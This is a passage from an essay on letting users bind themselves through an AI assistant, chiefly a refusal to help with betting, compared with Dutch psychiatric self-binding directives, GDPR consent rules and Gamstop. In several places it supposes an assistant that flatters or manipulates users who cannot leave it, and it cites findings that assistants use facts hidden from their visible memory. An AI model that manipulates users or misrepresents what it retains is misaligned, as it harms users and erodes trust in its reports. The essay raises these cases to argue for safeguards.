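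Joel Feinberg defended a position close to Mill's in *Harm to Self* (1986). He would let the state interfere in this way only when a choice is not voluntary enough, or for long enough to find out whether it is. The riskier and less reversible the choice, the more voluntary it has to be. On this view, one reason for a court to refuse to enforce a slavery contract is that it could hardly ever be sure the person had freely agreed to it.

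A calm bettor who accepts a ban on betting can meet Feinberg's standard, because they know what they have lost and the ban ends. A lock on leaving the assistant is harder to justify this way, since the user has to judge how likely the assistant is to manipulate them. If the assistant is already manipulating them, it may have distorted that judgment.

Refusing to enforce a promise interferes less with people's choices than forbidding it. If a court won't enforce a user's promise to stay with an assistant for six months, the user can still choose to keep using it for that long. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin argued in 2000 that a court need not be acting paternalistically when it declines to enforce a grossly unfair contract, since it may just be unwilling to help one side exploit the other. This argument is weaker for software, because a provider can lock users in without a court's help. To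 prevent that, a legislature would have to forbid providers from building the lock, and some competent adults would lose an option they wanted.

Paternalism is therefore a fair objection, up to a point, to a legal ban, but a much weaker one to advice, because a person can have the right to accept a bargain and still have good reason to turn it down. The main reason to turn this one down is that giving up an act, such as betting, differs from giving up the power to judge one's helper. A bettor who can't bet can still notice that the assistant has started to flatter them, ask a friend about it and leave. If they can't leave, they may notice the flattery but be unable to do much about it.

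### What data law does to a promise never to delete

European law already does not let people sign away one form of exit. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, anyone who has consented to the use of their personal data can withdraw that consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as consenting. The regulation makes no exception for people who promised not to withdraw. If the bettor agreed with one click to let a provider store and use the promise, a two-week procedure for withdrawing would break the rule.

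Withdrawing consent does not make earlier uses of the data unlawful, but it lets the person demand erasure unless the provider has another legal ground for keeping the data. Performing a contract is one such ground, so a provider could argue that remembering the promise is the service the bettor ordered. That argument might work for a promise to finish a novel, but it is weaker for gambling, because a note that someone has a gambling disorder is probably health data, for which a contract alone is not enough. Providers usually need explicit consent, which the user can withdraw.

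Under these rules, a user who says "I will never delete this" can still change their mind, so a commitment that depends on undeletable memory is legally weak in Europe. A commitment that depends on something else, such as a passcode a friend keeps, still works after the user deletes everything the assistant has stored. Basing a commitment on preventing the user from leaving is also risky in China, where companion services must offer a convenient way to leave.

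### Patients who consent in advance

Some people have good reason to temporarily give up the power to judge their helpers. During a manic or psychotic episode, a person may refuse treatment that they would want when well. A self-binding directive, also called a Ulysses contract, lets a patient consent in advance to compulsory care in a future crisis and instruct clinicians to overrule the patient's expected refusal. Unlike an ordinary advance directive, it is signed by a member of the treatment team, and the patient cannot revoke it in the circumstances it was written for, as *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* explains.

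The Netherlands has had a law on these directives since 2008 and revised it in 2020. *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making* (Gloeckler, Scholten and Biller-Andorno, 2025) sets out the law's requirements. Fivoor, a Dutch mental healthcare organisation, describes the procedure for enforcing a directive in its *factsheet zelfverbindingsverklaring*.

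| Question | Dutch self-binding directive | Typical lock sold by an app |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks that the person can decide? | An assessor, when the patient writes the directive | Nobody |
| What must the person specify? | When care should start, what kind, for how long, and a contact person | Whatever the sign-up screen asks for |
| Who may enforce it? | Clinicians, after an independent psychiatrist has reported, a prosecutor has applied and a judge has agreed | The software, at once |
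| When does it end? | On the date the patient set for the directive, with a separate limit on each period of care | Depends on the terms |
| How can the person cancel it? | By meeting the same conditions as for making it, including the capacity check | By persuading the company, or not at all |

Under this system, the patient's objection can be overruled, but no single party makes that decision. The clinician who wants to start treatment has to convince people outside the treatment team. The judge must rule within three working days of receiving the application.

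Studies have mostly found that patients favour self-binding. In a 2017 survey sent out through the charity Bipolar UK, 77% of 932 people with bipolar disorder thought it was a good idea. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analyses the reasons that 565 of them gave. Among those in favour, 89% said that illness distorted their thinking. Of the 65 people against it, 40% said that their thinking when unwell could still be valid, and about half had practical concerns.

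Only 5.6% of the people on the charity's mailing list completed the survey, and the question began by telling them that some people think self-binding is a good idea. Respondents were also judging an arrangement that few of them could have tried. For *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023) interviewed seven Dutch patients who had tried it, along with 13 professionals and a policy expert. Most interviewees saw greater autonomy as the main benefit. One patient valued being able to get help early, because their episodes never became dangerous enough to qualify for compulsory care without a directive.

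Interviewees also described practical problems. One patient's directive asked for medication immediately on admission, but the ward learned of the directive only a week later. A nurse recalled a case in which everyone, including the court, agreed that treatment had to start, yet the authorisation did not arrive within the three days. Another patient's directive allowed for "a bit of excitement", but the patient found it hard to say where that ended and mania began. Few people in the Netherlands have a directive, and those who do are likely to think well of them.

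Ruhr University Bochum (2023) reports that a German, British and Dutch research team judged the benefits of self-binding to clearly outweigh the risks. Researchers disagree about how much procedure can be required before those benefits are lost. Berghmans and van der Zanden argue in *Choosing to limit choice* (2012) that too many detailed rules threaten the patient empowerment self-binding is supposed to bring. Van Melle and colleagues want to keep the judge but shorten the wait to 24 hours.

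### Where the comparison with an assistant fails

The Dutch law shows that a democratic country can let people place strict limits on their own later choices. It gives less support to a commercial lock-in, because a psychiatrist has professional duties to the patient and can lose a licence for breaking them, while an AI provider is selling a product and has no comparable duty. The directive also arranges treatment for an illness rather than guaranteeing a clinic six months of the patient's business.

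The state of mind is different too. Most supporters of self-binding in the survey described a clear shift in their thinking when ill. The bettor at kick-off feels a strong pull but can usually still understand the odds and the consequences. Some people with severe addictions may be closer to the psychiatric case, but it is hard to tell which ones from a chat.

Patients also tend to write directives from experience. One Dutch patient described learning more from each episode, such as which medicines helped, and adding it to the directive. The bettor's comparable experience of betting supports a strict ban on betting, but it doesn't help them judge a lock on leaving the assistant, because they probably have no experience of being manipulated by one.

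In one respect, a betting lock is easier to justify than giving someone medication against their will. Refusing to help with a bet is far less intrusive, so it needs fewer safeguards. A judge's ruling within three working days would also come too late for a match that starts in ten minutes.

### Five conditions for an acceptable limit

A reasonable limit restricts one act and leaves the user free to quit the assistant. This protects the user from being trapped with a bad assistant, the largest harm from the broad lock in the earlier numerical illustration. A narrow limit is almost as effective as a broad one when the act is easy to define. Betting is fairly easy to define, although a determined bettor may switch to something similar, such as speculative trading with borrowed money. A promise to eat better is much vaguer, so a narrow rule leaves more gaps.

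The limit should also expire, because users' lives and the models they use change, and nobody can know today what they would be tied to in five years. Expiry ends the protection too, which can be serious for someone with a long-standing gambling problem, but that person can choose a longer ban on betting or renew a short one. If the lock costs money, renewal should require a new decision. Gamstop instead continues the exclusion until the person asks to end it, but this does little harm because the service is free and the person loses only the ability to gamble.

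Someone other than the provider, such as a friend, counsellor or doctor, should be able to release the user early, because a provider that reviews requests to leave is judging complaints about itself. This makes the commitment moderately less binding, since friends give in and the bettor knows which ones give in fastest. It also gives the chosen person power over the user, which a controlling partner could abuse. A psychologist in the Dutch interviews described a patient with an intellectual disability whose partner and professionals had to check each other's influence on the directive. An assistant's user could take a similar precaution by naming two people who don't depend on each other.

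Deletion, outside advice and switching must stay available throughout. They protect the user if the assistant turns out to be manipulative, so they must work as soon as the user has doubts. Of all the conditions, this one weakens a limit the most, because the bettor can open a rival assistant within minutes. But a ban doesn't have to depend on an assistant. Gamstop, a bank's block on gambling payments and a website filter with a friend's passcode all work whichever assistant the bettor asks for help.

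Finally, the user should be able to tighten the limit quickly but loosen it only after a delay. The delay removes the immediate reward that makes the temptation so strong. In the first betting example, the bet was worth 6 − 5 = +1 on the night. If release takes 24 hours, a request on Saturday allows a bet only on Sunday. The bettor then halves the value of the excitement as well as the later losses, which makes the bet worth 3 − 5 = −2, so the bettor has no reason to request release.

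The same delay lets through someone who has really changed their mind. If a bet were worth 12 to them against a later loss of 10, it would still be worth 6 − 5 = +1 a day ahead, so they would ask for release and wait. A lock with no release would stop both people. A delay doesn't protect against a craving that outlasts the wait or returns just as the release takes effect. Both can happen in addiction, and a longer wait or requiring a friend's agreement would help.

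Without the delay, people tend to choose weaker limits over time. Lukoff and colleagues cite research on HabitLab, a tool for cutting time online, whose users started with difficult settings and gradually moved to easier ones while still hoping to return to the difficult ones.

The delay has to apply only to betting, because whether a delay protects someone depends on which choice it slows. German law lets psychiatric patients refuse treatment in an advance directive and later revoke the refusal without any formalities. Gloeckler and colleagues think this makes sense, because refusing treatment can be dangerous and changing one's mind to accept care is relatively safe. The safer choice for the bettor is usually to bet less, while the safer choice with a suspect assistant is to leave. A delay that sensibly slows a return to betting should therefore never slow deletion or switching.

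Letting users tighten a rule quickly carries a smaller risk. On Sunday morning, when the bettor feels guilty about Saturday, an assistant could suggest a much longer lock. Most of that risk would be removed if users could make the rule stricter at any time but could extend its end date only after a few days to think.

### Three versions of the betting promise

Suppose the bettor can choose between three six-month arrangements. In the captive plan, the assistant refuses all help with betting, the provider stores the promise in memory that the bettor cannot delete, and the app blocks rival assistants. The provider reviews any request for release. In the account refusal, the assistant refuses in every chat on the account, including temporary ones. A friend can agree to an early release, which takes effect after 24 hours. In the outside ban, the bettor registers with Gamstop, and the assistant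 keeps only an ordinary note that the bettor can delete.

| Condition | Captive plan | Account refusal | Outside ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers only betting | No, it blocks rival assistants too | Yes | Yes |
| Expires | Yes | Yes | Yes, when the bettor asks after six months |
| Someone other than the provider can release it | No | Yes, the friend | Nobody can release it early |
| Deletion, advice and switching stay open | No | Yes, except for one dated setting | Yes |
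| Quick to tighten, slow to loosen | Yes, but leaving is slow too | Yes | Yes |
| Main gap | A borrowed phone | Any rival assistant | Unlicensed betting sites |

The bettor should refuse the captive plan, which is the hardest of the three to leave. Its only real advantage over the other two is that it keeps rival assistants from helping with a bet, and it does this by making them unavailable for every other purpose too.

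On a strict reading, Gamstop fails the condition about early release. That seems acceptable, because the condition exists to keep a company from deciding a request in which it has a stake, and Gamstop has no stake in which assistant anyone uses. The bettor is also unlikely to have a good reason to gamble before the six months end. A restriction that nobody can lift early is much easier to accept on gambling than on an assistant, a bank account or a phone.

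The outside ban and the account refusal work well together. Gamstop covers the licensed operators, and the assistant refuses to point the bettor towards the others. A rival assistant may still point the bettor to them. Closing that gap without trapping the user would require a shared register that every assistant had to consult. It would hold little more than an identity, a type of request and an end date. The bettor could then move to any provider and meet the same refusal. The register would take away some of users' privacy and require identity checks, which is a lot to ask of everyone for the sake of the few who need it, so a voluntary register would be easier to defend.

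### Memory that users can inspect and edit

The account refusal needs one exception to free deletion, and a provider could disguise self-serving restrictions on leaving as such an exception. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) proposes that regulators should be able to require certain features in the interfaces of AI agents, which are assistants that carry out tasks in several steps. The paper examines 22 such systems and identifies six design patterns suited to regulation, including memory that users can inspect, change and delete.

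Many developers already offer this feature because users like it. Feng and colleagues would still regulate it, since a company might remove it for convenience, under market pressure or after an experiment on its users. They also warn against burying the controls deep in a settings menu, and suggest that rules could cover how many clicks it takes to reach them. Controls that are easy to reach would help a user who has only brief doubts about an assistant.

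A rule that all memory must be editable would, taken literally, forbid a stored promise that the bettor can't erase on Saturday night. Another of the six patterns offers a way around this by letting users write their own rules for an agent, such as when it must ask for approval, which override its default behaviour. A refusal to help with betting could be one of these rules, stored separately from memory. The user could then delete every stored fact, summary and past chat at once, and only the rule would remain until its end date or an agreed release.

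The exception would have to be very narrow. The rule should cover one type of request, show its end date on the same screen as the rest of the memory, and contain nothing about the user's character or history. A manipulative assistant can do little harm with a line reading "no help with betting until 1 June", but a paragraph about the user's weak impulse control could influence every later reply. In Europe, the user's right to withdraw consent might override even the one-line rule.

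An editing right also covers only what is on the list users can edit. Jarin and colleagues found that several assistants could repeat facts their visible memory did not show, so the rule should cover everything the assistant can use. Regulators would have to test whether assistants comply, and Feng and colleagues recommend preparing evaluators to check that required features work as intended.

### Whether a commitment with an open exit still binds

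A sceptic will say that all this care defeats the purpose, because if the bettor can delete the assistant and open another, the promise binds only someone who already wants to keep it. Lukoff and colleagues faced the same objection with SwitchTube, which has no penalty for giving up, and concede that an interface users can freely switch out of sounds like a paradox.

Their experiment gives a partial answer. Participants spent a week with each of three versions of the app. One put recommendations first, one put search first, and one let them switch between the two. After using the app, they rated from 1 to 7 how well the session had supported their personal goals. The median rating was 4.3 with recommendations first, 4.8 with search first and 5.3 when they could switch. Participants used the switch a median of 8.5 times in the week, often to search for something specific and then look at related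 videos.

The switchable version clearly beat the one that led with recommendations. Its advantage over the fixed search version was statistically significant only for satisfaction, so the study does not show that a free exit helps people keep to their goals better than a fixed limit does. Participants all used the switchable version last, when they knew the app best, and the researchers did not measure how much time they spent on YouTube itself.

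Lukoff and colleagues think the switch worked because people could keep tempting videos out of sight until they had done what they came for. Psychological research increasingly suggests that people with good self-control mostly avoid temptations rather than resist them. An assistant can help users avoid temptation without any lock. It can leave betting odds out of a football news summary, and on Friday it can suggest plans for Saturday afternoon, so that it has less need to argue with the user at kick-off.

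The Indian savings experiment shows another way a breakable commitment can work. Fennell explains that households with an ambitious savings target and two envelopes were very likely to open one in a given week, but often left the other sealed. Those with the same target in a single envelope saved the least. Fennell connects this to a familiar problem with rigid rules, which is that people may give up altogether after one lapse. This suggests dividing the bettor's promise into separate weeks, so that a bet on one Saturday breaks only that week's promise.

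Fennell also sees a drawback to such flexibility. Discussing retirement savings, she notes that frequent chances to leave may attract more people to a scheme but make a larger share of them drop out. Suppose 20 bettors in 100 would accept a strict lock and 15 of them would keep to it. A looser lock that 50 would accept does more good overall if more than 15 of them keep to it. That comparison is useful to a regulator or a company, but not to a bettor who knows they would drop out of the looser one.

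A bettor like that needs a stricter constraint than an assistant's refusal, and several are available. The delay before release, the block on payments and Gamstop all stay in place when the bettor deletes an assistant, so leaving the assistant doesn't end the commitment.

Some people will still find that a rival chatbot leads them to an unlicensed betting site every time. They might reasonably accept a block on rival assistants on their own devices during the hours when they usually bet, with a friend holding the passcode. If the block lasted eight hours on a Saturday, they would have the other 160 hours of the week to ask a different assistant whether their usual one was treating them well, and they could phone a person at any time.
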